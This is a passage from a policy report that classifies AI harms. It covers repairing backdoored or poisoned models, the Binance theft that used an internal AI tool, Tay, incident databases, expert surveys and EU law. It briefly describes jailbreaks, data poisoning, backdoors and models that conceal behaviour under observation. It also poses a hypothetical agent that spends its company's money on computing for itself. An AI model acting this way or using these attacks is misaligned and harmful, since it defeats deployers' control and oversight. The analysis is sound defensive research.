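A programmer can usually fix a flaw in ordinary software by locating it, changing a few lines, testing the result and sending users an update. Each of these steps is harder with a learned model. An organisation that could find a fault in open-source code may be unable to find one in a model's parameters. Training also spreads the influence of corrupted text across many parameters, so deleting a single one would not remove it.

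The most reliable repair is to remove the bad data and train again, but developers first have to identify that data. Graf and colleagues warn that developers may have to start from scratch if the data entered during the first round of training. Adjusting the existing model takes less computation but gives weaker assurance. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened their language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the corrupted examples.

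Another way to counter a backdoor is to cut out parts of the network, but the results are uneven. When Hughes and colleagues removed half of certain components, a backdoor that suppressed refusals succeeded 7–10% of the time instead of about 21%, but the model also lost about a quarter of its score on a general knowledge test. Heavier cuts raised a different backdoor's success rate from 46% to between 61% and 81%, while the model's general knowledge fell to the level of guessing. A software patch can also introduce new faults, but programmers can usually see what they changed.

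A flawed model is also harder to fix once it has been distributed, because other companies may have built their own products on it, and updating the original doesn't repair them. While the developer works on a replacement, deployers can return to an earlier version, block a known trigger or remove the model's ability to act.

People who find a weakness in a learned model should tell the developer promptly, and the developer should warn deployers before a full repair is ready. A normal software notice lists the product, the version and the flaw. A notice about a poisoned model should also list the data source, if known, and any models built on the poisoned one. The codes in the NIST taxonomy, such as NISTAML.023 for backdoor poisoning, could give these notices a common vocabulary. The codes identify only types of attack, so someone would still have to keep a list of affected models.

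Researchers differ in how much they publish. Souly and colleagues released their results but withheld code and data that could help attackers. They argued that publicity favours defenders, who can inspect the data and the model after the attacker has chosen the corrupted text. Hughes and colleagues released all their poisoned models and their evaluation code, which lets others test new scanners on known cases. Both choices are reasonable, because a poisoned model poses little danger while it stays labelled as poisoned, but a working method for corrupting new models would be harder to contain.

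## Cases that belong to more than one category

A poisoned model is fairly easy to classify once investigators have found the corrupted data. Other cases are hard to classify even when everyone agrees on the facts, because several causes combined or nobody can say what the people responsible intended. The classification still matters because a different party has the duty to act in each category.

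### Attacks that enable misuse

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed a North Korean hacking group, and North Korea denied it. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the attackers spent five months getting into employees' computers. On 20 October they used one engineer's computer and an internal Binance AI tool to take control of the systems of two developers who worked on the exchange's wallets.

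The right label depends on how the attackers got the AI tool to help them. If they gave it ordinary commands from the engineer's account, it did what it would have done for the engineer, and they misused it. If they hid instructions in text that it read, they exploited a weakness in the model. Either way, a conventional break-in gave them the chance to abuse the tool.

Hoffmann observes that people often attack AI systems to misuse them. The usual method is jailbreaking, in which a user writes a prompt that bypasses the developer's restrictions on a model. Hackers have used dozens of such prompts to obtain phishing emails, scam websites and malware. A conversation that produces a phishing email this way belongs to both categories, since the user attacks the model with the prompt and misuses it to get the email.

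Calling the Binance theft misuse puts the responsibility on the thieves. It leads to a police investigation and an effort to trace the money, but a government that denies any involvement is unlikely to hand over suspects. If the theft is instead called a vulnerability, the duty falls on Binance, because it decided what its tool could reach. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, takes the second view in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. He says the victim's AI was the new element and that the other steps were familiar, including the use of an overly broad deployment permission. This implies the old remedy of giving each tool and account only the access it needs.

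Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after users got it to post racist messages. Some users had Tay repeat what they typed, which was misuse of a working feature. Others influenced what it learned from its conversations, which was data poisoning.

The misuse label is of little use in Tay's case. Twitter could have closed some accounts, but talking to a chatbot is not a computer crime, and other users could have done the same the next day. Only Microsoft could reliably have prevented the harm, by filtering what Tay learned and testing each update before release. It could also easily have foreseen hostile strangers on a public platform. Binance has a slightly better excuse, which the next company will not have, because Segal calls this the first large incident in which anyone has publicly asked what hackers could do with a company's own AI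 tools.

Mass reporting on TikTok also fits more than one category. Hoffmann describes how trolls reported posts by creators from minority groups, knowing that the platform sometimes removes a post automatically after enough reports. Penalties grew with the number of reports, even if an appeal found that the creator had broken no rule. Hoffmann classifies this as misuse, which suggests finding and punishing the trolls. If TikTok treated it as a weakness in its removal rule, it could stop counting reports that its reviewers had rejected. That would probably work better, since trolls can open new accounts.

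A mixed case can also begin with an error. The OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Review Fails to Detect Vulnerability, Enabling $100 Million Bitcoin Theft* (2026) describes how the Canadian company Coinkite used AI tools to review the code of its Coldcard bitcoin wallet. The tools missed a critical flaw in how parts of the software interacted, and thieves exploited it. Whether the AI contributed to the loss depends on what Coinkite would have done without it. The AI did contribute if it replaced an expert who would have found the flaw, but not if it only supplemented a human review that also missed it, because the theft would then have happened anyway.

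### Foreseeable harm that nobody wanted

The Binance thieves clearly meant to steal, but intent is harder to judge when a developer or deployer wants no harm but ignores an obvious danger. Hoffmann treats intent as a spectrum and presumes that harm was unintentional unless there is evidence otherwise. She uses this presumption to classify cases that could be either harm by design or integration harm. She suggests that future work use a finer scale.

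Lawyers already have such a scale. A comment on the online essay *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* lists five levels of culpability. The table applies them to an invented online bookshop whose search engine ranks books with false claims about vaccines above accurate ones. (Hoffmann cites an audit that found this pattern on Amazon.)

| Level | The bookshop's state of mind | Evidence that would show it |
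|---|---|---|
| Intent | It wanted customers to see the false claims | An instruction to promote those books |
| Oblique intent | It had another aim but knew this would happen | A forecast that managers read and accepted |
| Recklessness | It knew there was a chance and went ahead | A staff warning that nobody followed up |
| Negligence | It did not know but should have | No test of health-related searches before launch |
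| Accident | It could not reasonably have known | Careful tests that found nothing |

The bookshop can move up this scale without changing its code. If it never tested health searches, it was negligent. Once it has read an audit that describes the problem, leaving the ranking alone is at least reckless. Telling a company about a harm is therefore a form of oversight, because the company can no longer say that it did not know. A regulator could make this more effective by sending the audit formally and setting a deadline for a reply.

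Hoffmann's presumption groups the lower four levels together whenever the documents are missing. Under the MIT causal taxonomy, oblique intent would instead count as intentional, because the taxonomy treats any expected outcome that way. Hoffmann's rule suits a public database, where a false accusation of malice would be serious and the accused has little chance to reply. It would suit a regulator less well, because a company that kept no records would look more innocent than one whose staff had written down their concerns.

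A regulator could correct this by requiring deployers to record, before launch, which harms they considered and why they accepted the remaining risk. It could then treat a missing record as evidence of negligence. But lawyers might turn the records into a formality, and employees might become reluctant to put frank warnings in writing. Protecting staff who raise concerns would reduce the second problem.

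### Incentives and the dispute over "accident"

The scale of culpability measures one company's state of mind, so it is less informative when every company in a market is under the same pressure to take risks. The AI researcher David Krueger raised this problem in January 2023 in *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, an essay on the risk of AI causing human extinction.

Krueger argues that the terms "accident" and "misuse" are both misleading. "Accident" suggests an effect that nobody could have predicted, which excuses developers who should have known better. "Misuse" suggests someone who wants to destroy the world, and almost nobody does. He thinks it more likely that fairly ordinary, somewhat selfish people will accept some risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves. He compares this to climate change, and expects people to deploy any technology recklessly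 if its harms fall on outsiders, unless governments regulate it.

Rohin Shah, who was later first author on Google DeepMind's paper on technical safety, replied that people do assign blame for accidents when a company has sold a product. They call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and hold Boeing responsible. Shah thought "structural" sounded more like an excuse, because it implies that the system was at fault and no particular person or organisation did wrong. Krueger called this a good point, but still worried that people who blame the developer will think developers just need to be more careful, even though the incentives would still push them to be less careful.

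Steven Byrnes, another participant in the discussion, wanted to keep the distinction for newcomers. He finds that when he warns them about AI catastrophe, they tend to assume he means someone will cause it deliberately, even after he has told them repeatedly that he means a system its builders fail to control. He also mentioned that the US presidential commission on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident used "accident" in its title and still assigned plenty of blame. Another commenter objected that road safety specialists are abandoning the word because it suggests that no one is at fault.

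Much of this argument is about what a word implies. Krueger objected mainly to treating accident and misuse as the only two possibilities. Byrnes agreed that there are others, and gave the example of a war in which two countries tell their AI systems to win and humanity dies in the crossfire. The systems would have followed orders, but neither country would have wanted that result.

Byrnes and Krueger still disagreed about how often intent is unclear. Byrnes sees such cases as exceptions. He doubts anyone can put off building advanced AI forever, so he wants a technical plan for building it safely. Krueger thinks the line between intended and unintended outcomes becomes uncertain on closer inspection. He also believes countries could more easily agree never to build such systems than to wait until building them is safe. A government that shared Byrnes's view would spend more on technical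 research, while one that shared Krueger's would put more effort into treaties and regulation.

*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, written with the researcher Jess Whittlestone, avoids part of the dispute by treating structure as a perspective on any risk, including the risk of an accident or of misuse. On this view, it makes no sense to ask what share of the risk is structural, which counts against Krueger's claim that the large majority is. One can still ask how much changing incentives would reduce a given risk, compared with other measures.

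The essay described the 2018 Uber crash as partly an accident, and a critic objected that the engineers must have realised that turning off the emergency brake made the car less safe. In reply, one of the writers proposed the simpler approach of asking how much malice, incompetence and incentives each contributed. A case could be named after the largest of the three, but the writer doubted this would help, because it is unclear what it means for a case to be "mostly" one of them when causes mix.

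The Uber case seems to combine some incompetence with a strong incentive to make the car look good, but no malice. Better training would address only the incompetence. Requiring every company that tests self-driving cars to keep automatic emergency braking on would also address the incentive, because no company would gain an advantage by switching it off.

### Models that act against their developers' intentions

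Malice, incompetence and incentives all describe people. They leave out the possibility that a model pursues a goal that nobody gave it. Suppose a company lets an AI agent manage its software, and the agent starts spending the company's money on extra computing power for itself. Neither the developer nor the deployer wanted this, and no attacker was involved. The main classifications would treat the case very differently:

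| Classification | Where the agent belongs | Where an investigator would look first |
|---|---|---|
| MIT causal taxonomy | An intentional act by an AI system | What goal the agent was pursuing |
| *International AI Safety Report* | A malfunction, under loss of control | Why testing and control failed |
| NIST taxonomy | Out of scope, unless an attacker caused the behaviour | Whether someone tampered with the data, model or inputs |
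| The four categories used here | Direct failure | How the behaviour differed from what the developer meant to build |

The MIT taxonomy describes the behaviour best, because the agent bought the computing power in pursuit of a goal. But it leaves open what the developer and the deployer should have done. Calling the behaviour a "malfunction" suggests more directly that the developer is responsible, although the agent might be doing the rest of its work extremely well.

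NIST's limit makes sense for a guide to attacks, but nobody can apply it from the behaviour alone. An attacker could have planted the spending habit through poisoned data, or the agent could have developed it because training rewarded finishing tasks and extra computing power helped. The purchases would look the same either way, and only the training records, which the developer holds, could show which happened.

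A faulty formula gives an auditor the same wrong answers it gives everyone else, but researchers have found that AI models sometimes behave differently under observation or conceal what they are doing. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence that a model is safe, and the developer must combine test results with other evidence, such as monitoring records and knowledge of how it trained the model. The developer also has a commercial interest in concluding that the model is safe.

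Outside review can add to a developer's assessment of its own models. On 20 October 2026, the evaluation group METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but it based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

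METR's reason for agreeing matters more than the agreement itself. If a model is safe because its training worked, a more capable successor trained the same way might be safe too, but if it is safe because it could not do much damage, the argument weakens as models become more capable. A regulator who read only the conclusion could easily apply it to the next model, for which it might be false.

METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and these led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the published report could not have discovered this, so outside reviewers need access to confidential material and permission to publish their overall judgement, even if the details stay secret. With that access, someone without a stake in the product can say how uncertain the evidence is, though METR itself was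 still left with a best guess.

### Labels, scores and pathways

The simplest way to handle mixed cases is to give them several labels. Hoffmann did this with her sample of 200 incidents, so her mechanism counts do not add up to 200. The 89 incidents with an AI failure are 44.5% of the sample, but failures are not necessarily 44.5% of all causes. This method is quick enough for a large database, and it lets coders record each cause instead of choosing one. But "misuse and vulnerability" would describe both Binance and Tay without showing what happened first or which cause mattered more.

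A coder could instead score each cause separately. The next table does this for the three factors from the exchange about the Uber crash, with rough judgements rather than numbers.

| Case | Malice | Incompetence | Incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binance | High | Some, if the permission was too broad | Possible |
| Tay | High | High | Unclear |
| Uber | None | Some | High |
| Agent that buys computing power | None | Unclear | Unclear |

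These scores should not add up to 100%. If the theft from Binance needed both a thief and an overly broad permission, removing either would have prevented it, so each deserves full weight. Making the scores add up to a fixed total would make Binance look less responsible because the thieves were very malicious. The last row shows another limitation, which is that scores for human failings are of little use in assessing a misaligned model until someone has investigated how the developer trained and supervised it.

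Mapping the whole pathway takes the most work and gives the most practical guidance. It sets out each step from the first cause to the damage and who could have interrupted it. Hoffmann's chain of harm does this for past incidents, but it starts at deployment, so it can miss decisions made during training. Developers can use the same method for possible future harms. Hoffmann points out that the European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose AI calls for them to specify the pathways by which a serious risk could materialise, and she proposes her six mechanisms as a starting point.

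Regulators can assign several labels to routine reports and save the extra work of tracing a full pathway for incidents that are severe or keep recurring.

### Worked pathway: the theft from Binance

The events that led to the theft began in June, when an engineer on Binance's wallet team tried to install a popular AI coding tool. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, reports that the engineer clicked a malicious advertisement and downloaded a tampered version of Homebrew, a program that software engineers use to install other programs. The headline overstates the role of vibe coding (letting an AI write most of the code), because the same trick would have worked with an advertisement for any popular tool.

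Binance noticed the infection and replaced the computer and the engineer's credentials. By then the attackers had learned what he did and who his colleagues were. In September they approached another engineer, who was looking for a new job, and offered him interviews with an invented company. They asked him to download a coding test, which replaced one of his normal tools with a version they controlled.

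| Date | Step | Who could have interrupted it | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | An engineer installs a tampered program | The advertising company; Binance | Check advertisers; allow only approved software |
| June | The attackers learn who is on the wallet team | Binance | Warn the whole team to expect personal approaches |
| September | A second engineer runs a fake coding test | The recruitment platform; the engineer; Binance | Verify employers; run unknown code on an isolated virtual computer |
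| 20 October | The attackers use the internal AI tool to help reach two developers' systems | Binance | Limit what the tool can do; require a second person's approval |
| 29 October | Stolen credentials let a malicious script reach the service that signs transfers | Binance | Require separate approval for unusual transfers |
| 29 October | Coins leave the exchange | Binance; other exchanges | Stop large outflows automatically; freeze stolen coins |

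Only the fourth step directly involves the AI tool. Restricting the tool might have stopped the attack, or the attackers might have found another way from the second engineer's computer to his colleagues. Someone who classified the whole event as an AI incident would probably focus on the tool and miss the five other steps.

Tracing the pathway also reveals an incentive to stay silent, which labeling the case "misuse" or "vulnerability" would not bring out. Segal points out that an employee who suspects a fake interview has to admit to job-hunting to report it, though he has no information that this happened at Binance. He suggests that companies promise in advance not to punish anyone for such a report, which costs very little and could bring a warning weeks earlier.

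A pathway can help a company set priorities. Suppose an attack has to pass five barriers, each with an independent 30% chance of stopping it. The attack then succeeds 17% of the time (0.7⁵). Raising every barrier to 40% would reduce this to 8% (0.6⁵), while raising only one to 90% would reduce it to about 2% (0.7⁴ × 0.1). Real barriers are not independent, since one stolen password may open several of them, so the strong barrier should rely on something the attacker is unlikely to have already.

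The last two steps at Binance were good places for such a barrier. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published the next day, reported no sign that the secret keys to its wallets had leaked. The thieves did not need the keys because they could submit withdrawals from inside the system. Constantin reports that they took 233.46 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP within four minutes, or nearly a million a second, which was too fast for any human reviewer to react. An automatic limit of 10 million a minute would have kept the loss over those four minutes to 40 million, about 17% of what they took, as long as the thieves could not change the limit.

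The limit would also have needed to cover other currencies, because the thieves moved on to bitcoin and other coins. AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) reports that they were still removing coins nearly four hours after the first theft, while Binance was trying to lock down its systems.

By 3 November, Binance and others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total. Binance promised to cover its customers' losses. It also rebuilt its systems and withdrew the affected engineers' credentials, as Cabral (2026) reports in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn heist*. New credentials are necessary, but Binance had also replaced credentials in June, and the attackers regained access through a colleague.

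## What incident records and expert surveys show about each category

Few AI harms get an investigation as thorough as the one at Binance. Most evidence about how often each kind of harm happens comes from short entries in public databases, and most evidence about future harm comes from surveys of experts.

### How incident databases are built and coded

The AI Incident Database, which opened in November 2020, collects harms and near misses from AI systems in use. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article. Volunteer editors review the submissions and group those about the same event under one incident number (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, 2025). By January 2025 the editors had grouped 4,406 media reports into 869 incidents, about five reports per incident.

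Outside groups then classify the entries, and each group is responsible for its own scheme. The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* contains three schemes: one on harms from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), one on technical causes, and the MIT taxonomies. Software assigned the MIT labels.

By mid-November 2026 the incident numbers had reached 1828, and they were rising faster than a year earlier. The *AI Incident Roundup* for August to October 2025 covers 101 new numbers (Atherton, 2025), and the one for May to July 2026 covers 148 (Atherton, 2026). The increase could reflect more harm, wider use of AI or more attention from journalists. The OECD's larger monitor, which gathers news articles automatically, listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards in November 2026, but incidents had fallen as a share of all news about AI.

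Some trackers cover a single type of harm. *AI Hacking Incidents* lists 289 reported cyberattacks since January 2023 in which the attackers used AI or credibly seem to have done so, and 177 of them date from 2026. It grades 146 as confirmed. The attackers used AI as a tool, so these cases are evidence about deliberate misuse and provide little information about weaknesses in AI systems themselves.

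The AI Incident Database counts each incident once, regardless of how much harm it caused, so its totals don't measure harm. In November 2026 it added a Taiwanese romance scam in which, according to prosecutors, a ring with voice-cloning software took at least $28 million from more than 20,000 people. It also added a crash in Toyooka, Japan, in which a self-driving bus hit a stone wall without injuring anyone.

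### What the sample of 200 incidents shows

Hoffmann derived her six mechanisms from a nonrandom set of cases, and the database then grew by more than half, so she checked them against the random sample of 200 incidents. AI failures were the most common mechanism, contributing to 44.5% of the sample. Allowing only for sampling error, the share in the whole database at that time was plausibly between about 38% and 51%. Most of the incidents were unintentional.

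Almost a quarter of the sample (48 cases) could be either misuse or harm by design. The records therefore cannot show whether banning purpose-built tools would prevent more harm than monitoring ordinary products more closely.

As of 2025, before the Binance theft, recorded attacks on AI systems were mostly experiments like the one on Tesla's autopilot. Security researchers found that an attacker could change the answers of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, and others got ChatGPT to reveal phone numbers and home addresses from its training data. A low count is weak evidence that models are secure, since a good backdoor stays hidden and goes unreported.

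Most of the 988 incidents in the AI Incident Database that have MIT labels are also classed as unintentional (560, against 416 intentional and 12 unclear). Malicious use is the largest of the seven MIT domains, with 283 incidents, whereas Hoffmann found that failures dominate. The difference comes mainly from how the two schemes treat bias. Hoffmann counts biased output as an AI failure, while the MIT taxonomy puts discrimination and toxic content in a separate domain. Adding the 219 incidents in that domain to the 261 under system safety and failures gives 480, or 49%, which is close to her figure.

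The labels for who caused the harm are less useful. The software attributed 699 incidents to AI systems and 281 to humans, and labeled 416 incidents intentional. At least 127 of the intentional incidents must therefore have been attributed to AI systems, even if every incident attributed to humans or to something else was intentional. Many of these are probably scams and deepfakes in which a person decided to deceive someone.

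### What the records leave out

Journalists prefer striking stories. Hoffmann expects the database to overstate misuse of generative AI, which has dominated public debate, and to understate the side effects of systems that work. Unequal coverage can even make the rarer harm look more common. If the press reports one in ten deepfake scams and one in 1,000 cases of harmful scheduling software, a database with 100 scams and 10 scheduling cases would reflect 1,000 actual scams and 10,000 actual scheduling cases.

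Some harms never occur as a single event. Hoffmann's examples are AI's energy consumption, the effect on education of overreliance on AI, and the effect of AI companions on human relationships. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Harm Taxonomy*, which rates the severity of incidents, also misses job losses that build up over many events. The domains for human-computer interaction and for socioeconomic and environmental harm together account for only about 40 of the 988 labelled incidents. This low count reflects what a database of events can record, and is not evidence that second-order effects are small.

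Companies also know about events that the public does not. Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, relays an Axios report of at least tens of thousands of incidents involving AI agents at OpenAI and elsewhere. Most are not known to have caused real-world harm, so many might not qualify for a public database. Still, the figure far exceeds the AI Incident Database's total for all kinds of AI since 2020. Hoffmann wants mandatory reporting partly because it would supply the missing facts about the systems involved.

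### Whether coders agree

Counts by category are only as reliable as the classification of the incidents. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a test in which two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified the same ten incidents, using only the database's reports and following the same instructions.

For ratings on an ordered scale, the study measured agreement with a weighted kappa:

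κ = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. This version weights each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two ratings, so 1 versus 4 counts nine times as much as 1 versus 2. The reviewers scored 0.56 on the risk level an incident would have under the EU's AI Act and 0.31 on the severity of the harm. The severity score means that two informed people with the same documents had only 31% less weighted disagreement than chance would predict. With ten incidents, both figures are very uncertain, but they are a reason to distrust fine comparisons of severity.

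The researchers wanted to see whether language models could do the coding. At first, four of the eight models did worse than chance on the AI Act levels. After the researchers clarified the instructions, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the agreement between the two human reviewers on all five classifications. This was easier than it sounds, because the researchers had refined the instructions on the same ten incidents and compared the model with labels the reviewers had agreed on after discussion, which should contain fewer mistakes than either reviewer's first attempt. The researchers plan a larger study with some incidents held back.

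### The survey of 272 experts

Incident records describe the past. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence about the next five years. It surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of them completed every round. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then change their own answers.

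The experts rated the 24 subdomains of the MIT taxonomy, each covering only the risks they knew about. The number qualified to rate a risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm such as a global collapse of democracy. They did this twice, once assuming that organisations and governments carry on as now and once assuming that they take practical, cost-effective precautions.

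These five risks had the highest average severity:

| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | With precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

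The order means little because only 0.05 points separate first place from fifth. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if no new precautions are taken, and none fell below 5% even with precautions.

These figures are probably better read as expressions of concern than as forecasts. The definition of catastrophe is broad enough that a financial loss alone can meet it. The researchers raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after pilot testers noted that some risks already cost more than that every year. The participants were specialists in AI risk, some of whom had put themselves forward, and earlier research found that such specialists give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasting do. Combining the 18 figures into a near-certainty of catastrophe would also be wrong, because one disaster could count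 under several headings.

The experts disagreed most about how likely a catastrophe was, though their typical estimates of harm clustered around "substantial", the middle level. The disagreement was wider for risks such as misalignment and power centralisation, which have no historical frequency to base estimates on, than for risks such as cybercrime, which have one. They agreed more about vulnerability and responsibility, rating users and the wider public as most vulnerable, and developers of general-purpose models and governments as most responsible. Their disagreement over the responsibility of intermediaries such as cloud providers is partly about values, which better data would not settle.

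When all the experts chose their top three concerns from the full list, no risk won a majority. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%. Overreliance on AI came eighth but ranked only 20th for severity, so the severity scale may miss something people worry about.

### How developers' and users' concerns compare

Rao and colleagues collected about 460,000 model cards, the documents that developers write to describe their models on the sharing site Hugging Face, as of July 2024. Only 64,116 had a section on risks, and about 85% of those sections contained nothing substantial, usually because the developer had left the template blank. The researchers compared the remaining sections with incidents and with the risks that academics describe.

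Malicious use made up 22% of recorded incidents, 17% of the risks academics listed and only 4% of those developers listed. Fraud and manipulation accounted for 15% of all incidents. Developers wrote mostly about bias and technical limitations, which they can measure without knowing who will use the model. This helps to explain why model cards are a poor guide to misuse. One card included the warning that a video model "outputs realistic faces", but a bank or a platform could not tell from this what to prepare for.

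The comparison is weakened by duplication in the developer figures, where 96% of the risk sections were exact copies of others, so a few popular models have a large influence. A language model also sorted the incidents and the developers' risks, and it agreed with human labels 83% of the time when the team tested it on the academics' list. Sorting errors could therefore explain the gap between 17% and 22%, but the gap between 4% and 22% is too large to explain that way.

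Users complain about yet another set of problems. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) builds a taxonomy from Reddit posts. The researchers used software to find 575,000 posts about AI harms from January 2025 to June 2026 and group their themes into 12 categories with 47 subcategories, without giving it an existing taxonomy to copy.

The result fully covers 13 of the 24 MIT subdomains and partly covers eight. It also includes harms not named in the MIT list, such as grief when a company withdraws an AI companion. About 8,500 posts describe this grief, with peaks in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model, and February 2026, when it permanently retired the model. This is a second-order effect because it involved no attack, misuse or malfunction, and a press-based database could easily miss it.

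The Reddit posts also underrepresent some people and harms. Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and well educated, and more than 70% of the posts concern harm to the person writing. Power centralisation, one of the experts' five most severe risks, has no category because so few people post about it. In a check of 50 posts that the software had selected, only 70% described an AI harm, which suggests that about 170,000 of the 575,000 do not. When two researchers judged the category labels on 60 posts, they agreed 71.7% of the time.

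The next table compares the sources. The matches are approximate, since none of the sources uses these four categories, and posts can belong to several groups.

| Category | Incident records | Developers' model cards | Reddit posts | Delphi experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate misuse | 22% of incidents | 4% of risks | Scams, deepfakes, malware | Weapons and cyberattacks in the top five |
| Direct failure | 89 of Hoffmann's 200 | Bias and technical limits, about 81% | Invented or inaccurate output, 16% | False information in the top five |
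| Second-order effect | Socioeconomic and environmental harm, 4% | Under 2% | Psychological distress, 14% | Power centralisation in the top five |
| Model vulnerability | Security attacks on AI, 1% | Privacy and security together, 3% | Prompt injection, leaked access keys | Not in the top five |

Direct failure is the only category prominent in every column. The prominence of second-order effects varies the most, because a source built from events or model descriptions has almost no way to record them. A regulator who relied on a single source would therefore miss the harms it doesn't capture, and combining two press-based databases would not help much.

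### Whether capability predicts harm

Hoffmann concludes from her cases, controversially, that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with a model's capabilities. The Arkansas formula, the COMPAS score and the Starbucks scheduler each did one job, and none was a powerful general-purpose model. Many policies identify advanced models by the computing power used to train them, and a rule like that would have missed all three systems. Hoffmann thinks that how people design, test and deploy a system, and the setting in which they use it, predict harm better than its capabilities do.

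Her cases strongly support the narrower claim that computing power is a poor guide to present harm. The claim about correlation is less secure, because she did not measure the systems' capabilities or calculate a correlation, and the database does not record how many systems of each kind are in use. Suppose that 1,000 simple systems cause 90 incidents and 10 powerful ones cause 10. Simple systems account for 90% of the incidents, but each powerful system causes about 11 times as many on average. If each powerful system also has 100 times as many users, the powerful ones cause fewer incidents per user. Without the numbers of systems and users, incident counts cannot show whether capability makes a system more dangerous.

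Supporters of rules based on capability also argue that past incident counts are a poor guide to rare, severe harm. Until someone uses a model to help build a weapon, incident databases cannot be used to distinguish models that have this ability from those that don't. Saeri and colleagues note a related difficulty in checking estimates for risks that have no historical frequency.

The following figures are invented. One group of systems causes 100 minor harms a year, each of size 1. Another has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a single harm of size 1,000,000.

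| | Minor harms | Severe harm |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number a year | 100 | 0.001 |
| Size of each | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| Expected harm a year | 100 | 1,000 |
| Likely record after ten years | 1,000 incidents | No incidents (99% likely) |

The severe risk carries ten times the expected harm, but after ten years an incident database would very probably contain only minor harms. Someone who allocated oversight by counting entries would then allocate none to the severe risk.

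The same example also shows the reply's weakness. If the yearly chance of a disaster were 1 in 10,000, the two risks would be equal, and at 1 in a million the minor harms would matter 100 times as much. Ten years without a disaster could not distinguish between these possibilities. By the reasoning used earlier for the Utah acne pilot, a clean record that short is compatible with a yearly chance as high as 26%. The reply depends on an estimate that incident data cannot supply, and anyone can make a risk look dominant by assuming a large enough disaster. A regulator should ask for a specific account of how the harm would happen, and for tests of whether current models have the abilities needed to cause it.

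### Frequency, severity and the allocation of oversight

To decide where to spend money, a regulator needs to know how easily each risk can be reduced, as well as its expected harm. Suppose a regulator can afford only one of two programmes. The first would halve the minor harms, which saves 50 a year. The second would make the severe harm less likely. Since the expected severe harm is 1,000, the second is better only if it lowers the chance by more than 5%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask their experts which precautions would work or what they would cost, so the survey's ranking is not enough to choose between such programmes.

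A regulator can also learn from results when harms are frequent. For example, it can see within a year or two whether a new complaints procedure has reduced the 100 cases a year. Many of these harms can be corrected or compensated afterwards. This favours measures that apply widely, whatever the system's size, such as testing, appeals and audits of decisions. It also matters who bears the loss. A harm of size 1 in the table could be a disabled person losing home care, which would be disastrous for that person even though it adds little to the total.

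No developer could pay compensation for a million deaths, so oversight of severe harms has to come before release. It can also focus on the few developers whose models might have dangerous capabilities. Computing power is a reasonable, easy first filter for choosing which models to test, though it is a bad way to identify systems that could wrongly cut someone's benefits.

Records of near misses can help estimate the risk of rare disasters. If a disaster requires three independent safeguards to fail, and each fails one time in ten, the combined chance is 1 in 1,000 for each attempt. Nobody could measure that directly, but a few hundred records of single failures would be enough to estimate the one-in-ten rate. In late October 2026, for example, AI agents run by the testing firm Trajectory Labs tried to exploit the website of the research organisation Epoch AI, according to a report in the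 AI Incident Database. Knowing which controls failed and which held would be more useful to a regulator than adding the incident to a total. As with the barriers at Binance, the safeguards may not be independent, so the records need enough detail to show whether safeguards tend to fail together.

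## How current law divides duties among the categories

Companies are more likely to record near misses if the law requires them to. The European Union (EU) has set out such duties in detail, mainly in the AI Act, a 2024 regulation that it amended in July 2026. The United States relies on voluntary guidance, a few state laws and general laws that predate AI. Neither system is organised by the four categories, but most rules fit one of them fairly well.

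### Whom the AI Act covers

The Act's strictness depends mainly on what a system is for. It bans some practices, sets detailed duties for "high-risk" systems, and leaves most other software alone apart from some transparency rules. High-risk systems are either for listed uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and deciding who gets public benefits, or part of products that already need outside safety approval, such as many medical devices. An AI that prescribed acne treatment, as in Utah, would probably belong to the second group. General-purpose models have separate rules.

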